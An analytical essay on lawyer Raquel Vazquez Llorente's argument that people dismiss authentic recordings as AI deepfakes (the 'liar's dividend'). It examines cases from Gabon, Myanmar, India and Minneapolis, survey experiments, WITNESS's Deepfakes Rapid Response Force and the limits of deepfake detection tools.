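# Raquel Vazquez Llorente on the liar's dividend and claims that real evidence is fake

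## Who Raquel Vazquez Llorente is and what she argues

Raquel Vazquez Llorente is a lawyer who works on photographs, video and audio as evidence of human rights abuses, and on how AI affects people's trust in them. She helped build eyeWitness to Atrocities, an organisation that began inside the International Bar Association and makes an app for filming abuses. The app logs data at the moment of recording and preserves the file's chain of custody, a method practitioners call controlled capture. According to the Reuters Institute's *Raquel Vázquez Llorente*, her work contributed to the first court case to use controlled capture. According to Tech Policy Press' *Raquel Vazquez Llorente*, she also represented the International Federation for Human Rights at the International Criminal Court before she joined the human rights organisation WITNESS, where she led law and policy work on emerging technology.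 She has since moved to Google, where an undated speakers' agency profile, Grupo BCC's *Raquel Vázquez*, lists her as Europe lead on AI policy and governance for the company's Centers of Excellence.

Vazquez Llorente made her argument about deepfakes while at WITNESS, so it does not represent Google's views. She worries that people will dismiss a real recording as fake because those it incriminates say AI made it. This concerns her more than fakes that pass for real, which are the focus of most public worry about AI fakes.

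She made the case in four texts for different readers. *To Protect Democracy in the Deepfake Era* is a December 2023 post on the blog of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *Deepfakes in the Dock* (2024), which appeared that winter in an American Bar Association magazine, is about the International Criminal Court. She wrote *Truth, Trust, and AI* with the legal scholar Yvonne McDermott Rees for the website Just Security in June 2024. The longest text is *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution*, a September 2024 WITNESS report on armed conflict and peace talks that she wrote with Gildea and anlen.

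### Synthetic media, deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Vazquez Llorente uses "synthetic media" to mean images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is a kind of synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The 2022 video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appears to tell his troops to surrender is a deepfake, while a picture made by typing a description into the image generator Dall-E is synthetic without being one. Few people outside specialist writing keep to this distinction, and in a public dispute "deepfake" often means any suspected AI fake.

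Real and synthetic media are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues describe a "hybrid media ecosystem", in which a video may combine real footage with a fake soundtrack, or show a real scene with an object removed. Ordinary phones use AI to sharpen photographs and adjust their lighting. A person could therefore truthfully say that AI had processed a photograph of a massacre, even though the photograph was still authentic evidence of it.

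The idea at the centre of her argument predates current image generators. In *Deep Fakes*, the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2018) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a wrongdoer gains when public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to call real evidence fake. They put it at the end of a long survey of harms and marked it as different in kind, because it involves denying something real, whereas every other harm on their list came from persuading people that something fictional had happened.

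*Deep Fakes* describes two ways for a liar to use the technology against a true accusation. The liar can fabricate a recording that contradicts it, which is risky wherever journalists or experts might expose the forgery, or can simply denounce an authentic recording as fake. Chesney and Citron call this second, easier method the liar's dividend. The excuse would baffle an audience that had never heard of deepfakes, and they expected the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes".

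That creates a problem for anyone who wants to fight deepfakes with public education, including WITNESS. In the Just Security article, Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees still recommend media literacy, but they want it to cover the technology's limits as well as its powers, and to avoid "adding to the rhetoric around generative AI". This is sensible as far as it goes, but we would need evidence to know whether a teacher can explain deepfakes this way without making the class more suspicious of real footage.

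Chesney and Citron were making a forecast. Their passage describes a hypothetical accusation based on genuine video and includes no actual case of a liar benefiting from the liar's dividend. Five years later, when generative AI had become a consumer product, Vazquez Llorente applied their forecast to people who film atrocities.

### How doubt becomes work for the people who film

Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees start their argument from the publicity around deepfakes. They observe that by mid-2024, stories about AI fabrications were appearing in the media almost daily, and anyone could make realistic images for as little as $20 a month. For their argument, it is enough that readers of those stories know malicious deepfakes are possible, even if few have encountered one.

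Vazquez Llorente and colleagues describe growing scepticism towards all media, including real footage. They cite earlier research in support, including two survey experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow on the effects of informing voters about deepfakes. They also borrow the phrase "reality apathy" from the writer Aviv Ovadya for what happens when people face so much misinformation that they give up trying to tell true from false.

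People implicated by a real recording can then exploit the doubt. The example in the Just Security article is a government that responds to video of its abuses by alleging AI manipulation. The denial relies only on the possibility that the video was fabricated, so the government does not need to identify a flaw in it, and an authentic video may not have one.

Finally, Vazquez Llorente argues that activists and journalists who publish a genuine video now have to show that it is genuine, which takes time and money and sometimes puts their safety at risk, while the person in the video only has to deny it. In her Council on Foreign Relations post she calls this the "burden of truth", a deliberate variation on the legal "burden of proof". She means a practical burden and does not suggest that judges have changed the rule about which party must prove what. She and McDermott Rees connect this with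 "epistemic injustice", a philosophers' term for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, because those with the least power are often the least believed. Their evidence is largely testimony from consultations that WITNESS held with grassroots groups in Latin America, Africa, the United States and South-East Asia.

This shift in the burden can happen even when a denial convinces nobody. A minister only has to say "that's AI", but the group that filmed the minister's soldiers must decide whether to commission a forensic analysis before it knows whether anyone believed the minister. A cautious group will prepare its answer before any minister has spoken. So a failed denial may still do damage, though the damage is smaller and more diffuse than that of an acquittal or a cancelled investigation.

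### Plausible deniability and plausible believability

In politics, "plausible deniability" usually means that an official can credibly claim not to have known about something. Vazquez Llorente uses the phrase for people who appear in real footage and can dismiss it as AI-made. In the two later texts, she pairs it with "plausible believability", the tendency of people to accept realistic fakes that fit their existing views.

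The two work together on the same audience. Suppose a viewer who supports one army in a war sees a genuine video of that army shelling a hospital and a synthetic video of the enemy doing so. The viewer can dismiss the genuine video because AI might have made it, and accept the synthetic one because it looks real and confirms what the viewer already thought. The viewer doesn't have to be consistent, and remembers that AI can fabricate video only when the clip is unwelcome.

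Chesney and Citron had also expected awareness of deepfakes to give "motivated reasoners", people who judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, a convenient excuse to dismiss true information. Vazquez Llorente adds that realistic fakes also give these people false evidence for what they want to believe.

It is in slight tension with reality apathy, which she also expects. People who have given up on telling true from false should doubt everything about equally, whatever side they are on, while motivated viewers should split according to their loyalties. Both could be true of different people, but the difference matters to a human rights group because a video of abuses might still persuade the uncommitted in a society of partisans, but would persuade hardly anyone in a society of the apathetic.

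The research that Vazquez Llorente and colleagues cite on selective belief is solid and mostly old, including a 1985 study by Vallone, Ross and Lepper of how people perceived bias in news coverage of the Beirut massacre. Research that old supports the claim that people judge what they see according to their politics, but it cannot show how much AI has strengthened this tendency.

Vazquez Llorente knows that the habit is old. *Deepfakes in the Dock* opens with William Mumler, a Boston engraver who sold grieving families photographs that seemed to show their dead relatives, apparently by exposing the same glass plate twice. At his trial for fraud in 1869, another photographer showed the court how easily this could be done by producing a picture of a client with the "ghost" of Abraham Lincoln. The court still acquitted Mumler. She concludes that people trust images that suit their view of the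 world, and that editing can be hard to prove even when everyone can see that it would be easy. The story illustrates plausible believability better than it does the liar's dividend, since Mumler's pictures were almost certainly fakes and he profited because people took them for real.

### Three claims that need different evidence

This argument combines three separate claims: that people call authentic recordings AI fakes, that they get away with it, and that the practice does more harm than convincing fakes do. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish that such denials occur, if someone independent has authenticated the recordings. To show that denials succeed, a researcher has to compare what an audience or a court concluded with what it would have concluded if nobody had mentioned AI. Powerful people escaped accountability long before deepfakes, so one who escapes it now after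 calling a recording a deepfake may have done so for another reason, such as friendly judges. Comparing the harms is harder still, because it requires a common measure of the damage from denials and the damage from fakes.

Vazquez Llorente's work is most useful on the claim that people deny real evidence by calling it fake. In the Council on Foreign Relations post, she says only that inconvenient truths "can be denied as deepfaked", without citing a case. The later texts give examples, from Gabon and Myanmar in *Deepfakes in the Dock* and from India in the WITNESS report.

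She is less consistent on whether these claims succeed. In *Deepfakes in the Dock* she predicts that, if courts do nothing about deepfakes, guilty people will be acquitted because deepfakes cast doubt on authentic evidence. A few months later, she and McDermott Rees reported a more modest effect. Their article draws on TRUE, a research project on trust in user-generated evidence, which is material that people record on their own devices and that may be used in legal proceedings. The project's review of case law found that parties seldom suggest that AI made such material, and in both of the article's examples the party alleging fakery lost. They write that allegations of AI manipulation "have not (yet) deeply impacted legal proceedings". This finding is about courts, where a judge can ask the denying party for reasons, whereas nobody has to give reasons on television or social media.

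Vazquez Llorente compares the two harms most directly in the Bar Association magazine. She writes that fakes may lead people to accept false information, but "the larger threat" is that the public or those in power can more easily dismiss real content. She doesn't measure either harm, but argues that a fake misleads people about the event it depicts, whereas general mistrust, once it enters a courtroom, "may poison the well of all audiovisual digital evidence".

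By June 2024 a version of the same comparison had become a hypothesis. Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees describe TRUE as a test of the idea that the biggest danger is "probably" how easily real footage can be dismissed, rather than fake footage reaching the courtroom. The project combines the legal review and interviews with lawyers, psychological experiments on what makes people believe a recording, and simulated juries. Swansea University said in its announcement of the project, *Trust in User-Generated Evidence TRUE Project Launches*, that no study had yet tested whether deepfakes would lead to mass mistrust of user-generated evidence. Vazquez Llorente sits on the project's advisory board.

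The WITNESS report of September 2024 is more cautious still. Its table of six threats to peace processes includes the dismissal of authentic media, alongside others such as the impersonation of political leaders, and does not rank them. The text with the boldest wording has the least evidence for it, but the later caution does not necessarily mean that Vazquez Llorente retreated from her claim, since the co-authors, readers and subjects all changed from one text to the next.

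There is a fair case against ranking the dismissal of real evidence as a larger threat than fakes, and some of it comes from Vazquez Llorente's own work. She and her colleagues warn that even a few very realistic fakes could do serious harm if released at a critical moment, such as during peace negotiations. They also discuss sexual deepfakes, which mostly target women and girls, humiliating them and driving them out of public life. Dismissing real evidence as fake causes no obvious equivalent harm. The ranking is easiest to defend if limited to evidence of abuses and crimes, where her own experience lies.

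She and her colleagues wrote that, as of September 2024, the main concern by volume was still mislabelled footage, such as old video presented as new, along with "shallowfakes", which people make with conventional editing. They added that malicious actors' adoption of generative AI "remains limited". Both judgements predate the public release of OpenAI's video generator, Sora.

Neither judgement counts against the liar's dividend, which depends on how many people have heard of deepfakes and hardly at all on how many deepfakes there are. But both affect what "larger" can mean. If malicious deepfakes were rare in 2024, false denials could have done more harm than deepfakes without doing very much, and they might still have done less than mislabelled video. Mislabelling had also long given liars an excuse, because a government could always say that a damaging video was old or came from another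 country. A journalist can often answer that by establishing where and when the video was shot. If the government says instead that AI made the video, a matching street and skyline help but don't prove that the video is real, since a forger could have started from images of a real street.

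## Recordings called fake in Gabon, Myanmar, India and Minneapolis

### Gabon, 2018: a president's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, left the country in October 2018 for medical treatment and did not appear in public for months. Some people said he was dead. In December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke but was in good shape, and at New Year the government released a video of him giving his customary address.

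Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo in the previous two elections, said the video was a deepfake. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), he pointed out that Bongo's face looked immobile and that his eyes moved out of step with his jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the average. The activist Marc Ona Essangui told the magazine that a stroke could explain all this. He thought that the man on screen was Bongo, and that the government was hiding how ill the president was. It had a motive, because the constitution required an election within 60 days if Bongo was found unfit to lead.

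The experts who looked at the video in early 2019 disagreed. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics then at Dartmouth College, told Mother Jones that "something doesn't look right", while Deeptrace Labs, a company that detects fake video, did not believe it was a deepfake. Neither would give a definitive answer. That October, MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported that later forensic analysis had found no manipulation. An undated page from MIT, *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, attributes Bongo's appearance to some mixture of make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Vazquez Llorente concludes that the video was "probably not a deepfake", which seems right, although failing to find manipulation does not prove there was none.

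A week after the broadcast, a group of soldiers tried and failed to seize power. Vazquez Llorente writes that the opposition's dismissal of the video precipitated the attempt, and MIT Technology Review likewise credits "the mere idea of deepfakes" with speeding up the crisis. The soldiers' own statements do not fit this account very well. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, the German broadcaster DW reported at the time. The plotters' statement, which the digital rights group Internet Without Borders quotes in *Gabon: Censorship On Health Of The President And Post-Truth*, condemned those displaying "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". The plotters were complaining about a real video of a sick man. Rumours of a deepfake may have added to the unease, but the plotters' case against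 Bongo did not depend on them.

Gabon is decent evidence that people will call a real recording a deepfake, but poor evidence that the accusation changed what happened next. It is also unclear whether anyone lied. Moubamba may have believed what he said, and the government had given him good reason to distrust it. Internet Without Borders reported that the government censored almost all the online news sites that criticised its secrecy about the president's health. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes a similar case in the United States in September 2025, when a glitch in a video of Donald Trump set off deepfake claims among people already speculating that he had had a stroke.

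### Myanmar, 2021: a confession on army television

In March 2021, weeks after Myanmar's army overthrew the government of Aung San Suu Kyi, the military channel Myawaddy broadcast a confession by one of her allies. Phyo Min Thein, the imprisoned former chief minister of the Yangon region, said on camera that he had visited Suu Kyi alone three or four times and given her silk, food, US dollars and gold bars in shopping bags.

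Many viewers thought the army had made the video with AI. The picture was poor, the sound seemed out of step with the speaker's lips, and his voice was odd. KrASIA's *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?* reproduced a post by the historian Thant Myint-U, who had met the speaker dozens of times and wrote that it did not sound like him at all. People ran the clip through free online detection tools, which put the chance of a deepfake above 90%, according to a University of Notre Dame summary of *The World Needs Deepfake Experts to Stem This Chaos*, an essay by Sam Gregory, who now runs WITNESS.

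Gregory came to think the tools were wrong. He told Coconuts, in *Is this guy for real?*, that the video was more likely "an actual forced confession" and that the strange visual details came from compression, which discards part of the picture to shrink the file. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues later stated as fact that the video was real and that the confession was forced and staged. In her Bar Association article, she had only called coercion likely. That wording is probably better, because forensic analysis of a file can't establish what happened to a prisoner before filming began.

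The word "fake" can mean that a recording is fabricated or that what someone says in it is untrue. A recording is authentic if the camera captured what it appears to show, and this one is probably authentic. That doesn't establish that Phyo Min Thein was telling the truth, because a statement read out under threat is not evidence that anybody took gold. Viewers who called the video a deepfake were right to distrust it, but probably for the wrong reason. Their mistake could have helped the army, which might have responded by proving the file authentic, as if that also proved the confession true. It also drew attention away from the treatment of Phyo Min Thein, which may have been the real abuse in the video.

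Nothing suggests that the accusation of fakery delayed the army's case against Suu Kyi. Reuters' *Myanmar authorities open new corruption cases against Suu Kyi* (2021) reported from state media that the authorities had opened new corruption proceedings against her in June 2021, which included the earlier allegations about money and gold. But Human Rights Myanmar's *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*, which discusses the country's 2026 election, still suggests that the military may have made deepfakes of opposition leaders confessing to corruption.

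### India, 2023: a minister and two leaked clips

The Indian case comes closest to what Chesney and Citron predicted, because a powerful man denied recordings of his own voice. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the Bharatiya Janata Party in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, released 26 seconds of poor-quality audio in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated". He told his followers never to trust audio without an attributable source, and mentioned the AI-generated songs of Drake and The Weeknd then in the news.

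Three days later Annamalai released a second clip, 56 seconds long and much clearer, in which the minister seemed to criticize his own party and praise its rival. According to South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023), Thiagarajan said a "blackmail gang" was releasing fabricated audio.

The news site Rest of World sent both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, the network of forensic experts that WITNESS runs, and three teams tested them separately. Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) sets out their results in unusual detail:

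- DeepMedia, a detection company, could not decide about the first clip because of the noise. Its software rated the second as authentic with 87% confidence, and its chief executive said that no current text-to-speech system could easily produce that southern Indian accent so well.
- Researchers at the University of Naples Federico II compared the clips with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches. The second clip matched his voice throughout. The first matched at the start and then drifted, perhaps because of the noise.
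- Reality Defender, another detection company, called the first clip "very likely fake" and the second likely authentic.

Vazquez Llorente and colleagues write that the first clip was unclear and the second authentic. That summary is fair, but it leaves out a disagreement among the three teams, one of which thought Thiagarajan was probably right about the first clip. He may have truthfully called one recording fake and then said the same about a real one. That would make it hard to sort politicians into honest victims of deepfakes and liars who exploit them.

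The denial's effect is harder to judge. About two weeks after the clips came out, the state's chief minister moved Thiagarajan from finance to information technology. Deccan Herald's *Stalin shifts PTR out of finance ministry in cabinet reshuffle* linked this demotion to the embarrassment. He stayed in the cabinet, perhaps because the denial saved him from dismissal, or perhaps because his party never believed it and wanted to avoid a public row. The expert results can't have affected the decision, because Rest of World published them in July, after the reshuffle.

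### The footage her argument is about

Vazquez Llorente worries most about a state dismissing a victim's video of its abuses, and none of the cases from Gabon, Myanmar and India plainly fits that description. In Gabon and Myanmar, the government released the video and its opponents called it fake. In India, the person who denied the recordings held power, but the recordings contained political gossip and allegations of corruption, and a rival party leaked them. The Just Security article does describe a government calling footage of its abuses AI-made, but that example is hypothetical.

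Gregory told Rest of World that Myanmar's army had challenged real evidence of human rights violations as fake. The article does not identify that evidence or specify whether the army blamed AI or used an older excuse, such as staging. In 2019 he told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil feared a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation, but he gave no example of this happening.

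At a United Nations AI summit in July 2025, Gregory described another recording, of a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader seemed to call for the bombing of civilians. Gregory's experts could not tell whether it was real. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), a record of the session, does not say whether the leader denied it. If he did, forensic analysis could not have refuted him, which makes this a better illustration of the danger than the Gabon case.

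The gap doesn't refute the argument. The minister who called a clip of his own gossip AI-generated showed that the excuse is available, and generals are unlikely to be more scrupulous about a massacre. Denials of atrocity footage may also be under-reported, since a clip from a remote village is less likely to reach three forensic teams than one of a finance minister. But a government accused of killing people has other excuses. It can claim that the dead were armed or that the enemy killed them, and authenticating the footage doesn't by itself disprove either claim. These examples don't show whether armies now blame AI first, or whether doing so serves them better than the old excuses did.

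Vazquez Llorente presents doubt as something the powerful use against people with little power, but in Gabon and Myanmar people with little power used it against official propaganda. They were probably wrong to think the recordings were made with AI, but they had good reason to distrust the official story. Knowing about deepfakes may have made them harder to fool, and an account of the liar's dividend should include that benefit.

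### Minneapolis, 2026: real video and an enhanced image

In early 2026, more than a year after the last of Vazquez Llorente's four texts, federal immigration agents shot several residents of Minneapolis, including Alex Pretti, who died. Bystanders and independent observers filmed the agents, and their videos contradicted what officials had said about the people shot. These events offer a test of the argument because they involve the kind of footage it concerns. An account by WITNESS credits the footage with exposing the violence and forcing "political and institutional responses". Gregory called it "clearly an affirmation that we can still show what's real with video".

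A strong version of her argument would predict nearly the opposite. Realistic AI video was by then cheap and familiar, and the authorities had good reason to want the footage discredited, but the footage still had its effect. WITNESS says officials gave false accounts of the victims, but does not report that they called the bystanders' videos AI-made.

After Pretti's death, someone used AI to make a frame from real footage of the killing look clearer and more dramatic, and the image spread online. According to WITNESS, its circulation "became a tool for discrediting authentic evidence". This is not quite like the Indian case or the liar's dividend as Chesney and Citron describe it, because critics who call the picture AI-made are telling the truth. Software that sharpens a blurred frame adds detail the camera never recorded. The critics deceive people when they go on to claim that the videos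 can't be trusted either. Someone who enhances a picture to help the victim can therefore give the other side a true claim to use against the real footage. Vazquez Llorente's idea of a hybrid media ecosystem fits this case better than her account of simple denial.

How much damage the image did is unclear. WITNESS does not name the people who used it against the real footage or measure how many viewers they persuaded, and it has warned about this danger since 2018, so it is not a neutral judge. Minneapolis was also a very favourable setting for genuine video, because several people were filming and the national press was paying attention. A forger would have to fake a set of videos that agree with one another, which is much harder than faking one. A lone witness with a phone in Myanmar has none of this protection, so the success of the Minneapolis footage does not refute what Vazquez Llorente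 says about such people.

### Reports of denial since 2025

Two of her former colleagues at WITNESS, Wojciak and anlen (2025), write in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that AI manipulation is increasing, but that the mislabelling of authentic content as AI-generated "is rising even faster". They connect this with new video generators, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which changed what people think AI can do. Their evidence is a year of suspicious files that journalists and fact-checkers sent in for analysis. They are well placed to notice a trend, but the article gives no counts and names no official who called real protest or war footage AI-made.

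People can also mislabel real recordings as fake by mistake. In November 2023 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, warned about deepfakes after seeing a video that appeared to show him dancing. Waghre (2026) points out in *Synthetic media in elections and politics in India* that the video was real and the dancer was a well-known lookalike. Modi had nothing obvious to gain from the mistake. If much of the rise that Wojciak and anlen describe consists of honest errors like his, it still hurts people with genuine footage, but it isn't a liar's dividend and would need a different remedy.

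War footage now gets forensic checks whether or not officials call it fake. The Washington Post consulted the forensics expert Siwei Lyu about a video of what appears to be a US missile striking near an Iranian elementary school, according to University at Buffalo's *Siwei Lyu Consulted by Washington Post on Missile Strike Video Verification*. The university mentions competing claims about the strike, but doesn't mention any official claiming that AI made the video.

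### Whether politicians gain by crying fake

Nobody can know what would have happened to Thiagarajan if he had said nothing, but experiments can compare the effects of different responses to a scandal. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The researchers showed participants reports of real scandals with hypothetical responses from the politicians involved, then compared how much support the politicians kept under each response.

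The study tested two ways a politician can falsely dismiss a true story as misinformation. One is to suggest that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other is to rally supporters by blaming the story on the politician's opponents. Both raised support for the politician, including outside the politician's own party, and both worked better than staying silent or apologising. This is the clearest evidence that the liar's dividend exists, because the groups differed only in what the politician said.

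But the claims worked against written reports of a scandal and largely failed against video. This is an uncomfortable result for Vazquez Llorente, whose argument is about video. She and her colleagues cite the paper in a footnote on growing public scepticism but don't discuss the difference between text and video. The experiments also found no fall in general trust in the media after a false claim. That counts a little against her fear of spreading mistrust, although a single exposure in a survey is very different from years of headlines about deepfakes. The comparison also leaves out audio recordings like the ones in Tamil Nadu, which show no face and often give analysts less to examine.

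The experiments show that a false claim of misinformation can win over some of the public, and there's no reason to think only Americans are susceptible. The finding about video is harder to apply to footage of soldiers shooting villagers. An American watching a politician on video usually sees a familiar person with a familiar voice. Atrocity footage tends to show uniformed strangers in a place the viewer doesn't know, and the person who filmed it may need to stay anonymous. Viewers have far fewer ways to judge whether such footage is real, so a denial could well work better against it.

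A politician who calls a recording fake during a scandal needs to keep voters' support, but a commander who does so may only need a foreign ministry to hesitate or a prosecutor to set the case aside. A survey of support for politicians doesn't measure either of those outcomes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran their experiments before the public could use Sora, when most people had good reason to think convincing video was hard to fake. If Wojciak and anlen are right about how newer generators have changed public belief, video may since have lost some of the protection the experiments found. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same authentic footage of an attack on civilians, telling half of them that the government responsible calls it AI-made, and asking everyone whether they would support an investigation.

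## What proving authenticity costs witnesses and journalists

A candidate for vice-president of Ghana dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake, and he didn't have to provide any evidence for the claim. Forensic experts working with WITNESS confirmed that the video was authentic but struggled to assemble evidence that would show this to anyone else, according to *TRIED* (2025), a WITNESS guide to judging detection tools by anlen and Wojciak.

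Vazquez Llorente calls this difference in effort the burden of truth. To answer a one-sentence denial, a human rights group may have to find the original file, trace whoever filmed it, look for other recordings of the event and persuade a forensic expert to help. Contacting a witness again can endanger them by drawing attention to them. The Just Security article adds that proving authenticity takes time from the group's other work, and that a mistake can badly damage its reputation. A single fake among a hundred videos would give officials an excuse to dismiss the genuine ones.

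Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees warn that this could become a new form of epistemic injustice. Philosophers mostly use the term for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve. The injustice described in the article can happen without a prejudiced listener, because proving that evidence is real is harder than denying it, and that already puts people with little power at a disadvantage.

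The consultations behind this warning included journalists, fact-checkers, technologists, human rights defenders and community activists, according to WITNESS's *Our 2023 and 2024 consultations*. Participants told WITNESS that public distrust was spreading to their own footage. Neither the Just Security article nor the September 2024 WITNESS report gives a figure for the time or money they spend proving it genuine. The consultations are good evidence that these groups feel the burden, but they can't show how large it is.

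### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, whose experts tested the Indian clips, illustrates what it takes to answer a claim that evidence is fake. WITNESS launched it in March 2023, after a year of workshops and consultations with more than 170 people from five continents. Its forensic experts work without pay.

A fact-checking organisation first checks the file itself. If it still suspects AI manipulation, and the file bears on human rights or democracy, it submits the case through a secure form. WITNESS then assesses the case and decides whether to escalate it to the experts, who aim to reply within 24 hours. They explain how they tested the file, what they concluded and where their models might be wrong. Most detection tools produce only a score, which journalists had found hard to interpret, so WITNESS helps turn the experts' analysis into language that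 journalists can publish.

In its first year the Force received 35 cases and escalated six, mainly from Nigeria, Sudan, India and Venezuela. Five of the six involved suspected AI audio. Between February and May 2024, as it opened to more countries with upcoming elections, it received another 16 and escalated ten. The share escalated to the experts rose from about one in six to more than six in ten. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues attribute the later escalations to the files' effect on local politics. The total of 51 cases in about fifteen months is very small for a service open to several continents.

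The experts took four to six hours on average, with occasional delays for reasons such as time zone differences. The first case they received was a recording from Nigeria, apparently of a phone call, with poor sound, background noise and people talking over one another. Most detection models learn from clean recordings, so one team asked for time to retrain its models on noisy ones. That made the results more accurate but delayed the response by ten days. That delay alone would add 15 hours to the average for 16 cases, so the published average must exclude it or measure something narrower. In a later summary, WITNESS says the experts could not reach a conclusion about a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures, apparently the same recording.

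During Sudan's civil war, a Sudanese researcher asked the Force about four audio clips and a video purportedly featuring Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. Dagalo was rumoured to be dead, so, as in Gabon, the question of whether the recordings were real was linked to whether he was alive. Very few Sudanese were checking facts about the war, and the foreign experts needed someone they could trust who knew the country. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues do not give the verdicts on the five files.

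WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* gives figures for roughly the first two years, as percentages without totals. Audio made up 64% of the cases, video 31% and images 5%. Africa, Asia and Europe each supplied between 28% and 30%, and Latin America the rest. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced tools available failed to give a reliable result. People send the Force files they couldn't resolve themselves, so the tools would probably do better on ordinary clips, but a recording that a government disputes is likely to be difficult.

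In September 2026, WITNESS launched its first regional force, in Brazil, ahead of the October elections, according to its *News and Events*. A local team should know the language and the politicians, which global experts often don't.

### Why a detection tool cannot settle the argument

A detection tool learns from examples of real and synthetic media, then looks for similar patterns in a new file. It becomes unreliable when the file differs from those examples, as footage of abuses often does. Social media platforms compress uploaded videos, which removes detail the tool may need. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran that someone had made by filming a monitor playing security-camera footage. Wojciak and anlen explain that each copy of this kind removes more of the information detectors use.

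The street scene caused a second problem because many detectors analyse faces, which makes them little use for explosions, fires or night operations. Loud music hid useful traces in an audio recording said to be of Georgia's president, and experts found that their tools were less accurate in Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the training data lacked them. The models also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan, partly because radio speech occupies different frequencies from the speech they were trained on.

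Experts who examined the data behind popular deepfake detectors found mostly white faces, and anlen and Wojciak report that this made content showing other people more likely to be labelled fake. "Epistemic injustice" seems to fit this bias even in the philosophers' stricter sense, since some people's genuine footage gets less credit because of who is in it, whether or not anyone intended this.

Even a detection tool that worked perfectly on familiar material could not prove that a recording was authentic. Traces of a known generator are evidence of AI, but a file without them may be real, may come from an unfamiliar generator, or may have lost the traces through compression. A recording of an actor imitating a politician's voice would also contain no traces of AI.

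Experts have to do more laborious work to show that a recording is authentic. One team made its own AI version of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with a recording said to be of him. In another Bolivian case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist helped confirm that a recording of the former president Evo Morales was authentic by studying its rhythm and grammar. Both men are public figures with plenty of recorded speech to compare. A villager who describes a massacre on camera may have none, and the Force ran into this problem even with a local journalist from Venezuela.

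### Tests of detection tools since 2024

In the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, Vazquez Llorente and anlen describe testing free and cheap detectors in February 2024. The tools have changed a great deal since. A detector that had flagged a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon passed it as real after they cropped and enlarged one part. When they played a fake phone call from President Biden aloud and re-recorded it, a tool rated the copy "highly likely real". They also used AI to add a tank to a genuine photograph of Ukrainian refugees, and a tool passed that as real too.

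The article calls plausible deniability the "biggest threat" from audiovisual AI, yet nearly all the detection failures it describes are fakes that tools accepted as real. These failures are a good reason to distrust a tool when it labels something real, but they don't show how often a tool would label a witness's real video fake.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested deepfake detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly about American politics. Some of the real files were included because people had wrongly called them deepfakes, so they resemble the material Vazquez Llorente worries about. The best commercial tool judged 94% of the images correctly. About 81% of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been right more often than any of the three commercial tools.

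These overall scores combine two kinds of error, flagging real videos as fake and accepting fakes as real, which matter to different people. The published rates imply that the collection contained a small sample of 32 real videos, and that a tool called AI or Not wrongly flagged 19 of them, more than half. Hive Moderation flagged only three, but it also accepted about two-thirds of the fakes. The paper's discussion describes Hive's error the other way round, which its own figures rule out.

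The New York Times tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in over 1,000 scans for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, published in early 2026. Overall, the tools did better on real images than on fakes, and they did well on real videos. They struggled with complicated scenes, and most missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered picture of a woman arrested in Minneapolis that the White House posted.

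This is somewhat reassuring for people with genuine footage, which is less likely to be wrongly labeled fake. But the real videos included recordings straight from an iPhone and clips downloaded from news sites, which are much cleaner than a file that has passed through five messaging groups. And if a detector labels many fakes as real, a "real" result won't persuade anyone who has a reason to doubt it.

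A correct verdict can also come too late. At the start of the war between Israel and Hamas, some people dismissed a picture of a charred body as AI-generated. Several experts said it was probably real, but according to The New York Times, doubt was already widespread by then.

### An invented example of 1,000 clips

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead people when most of the material is real. Suppose a human rights archive holds 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real clips.

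| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clips | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real clips | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All clips | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

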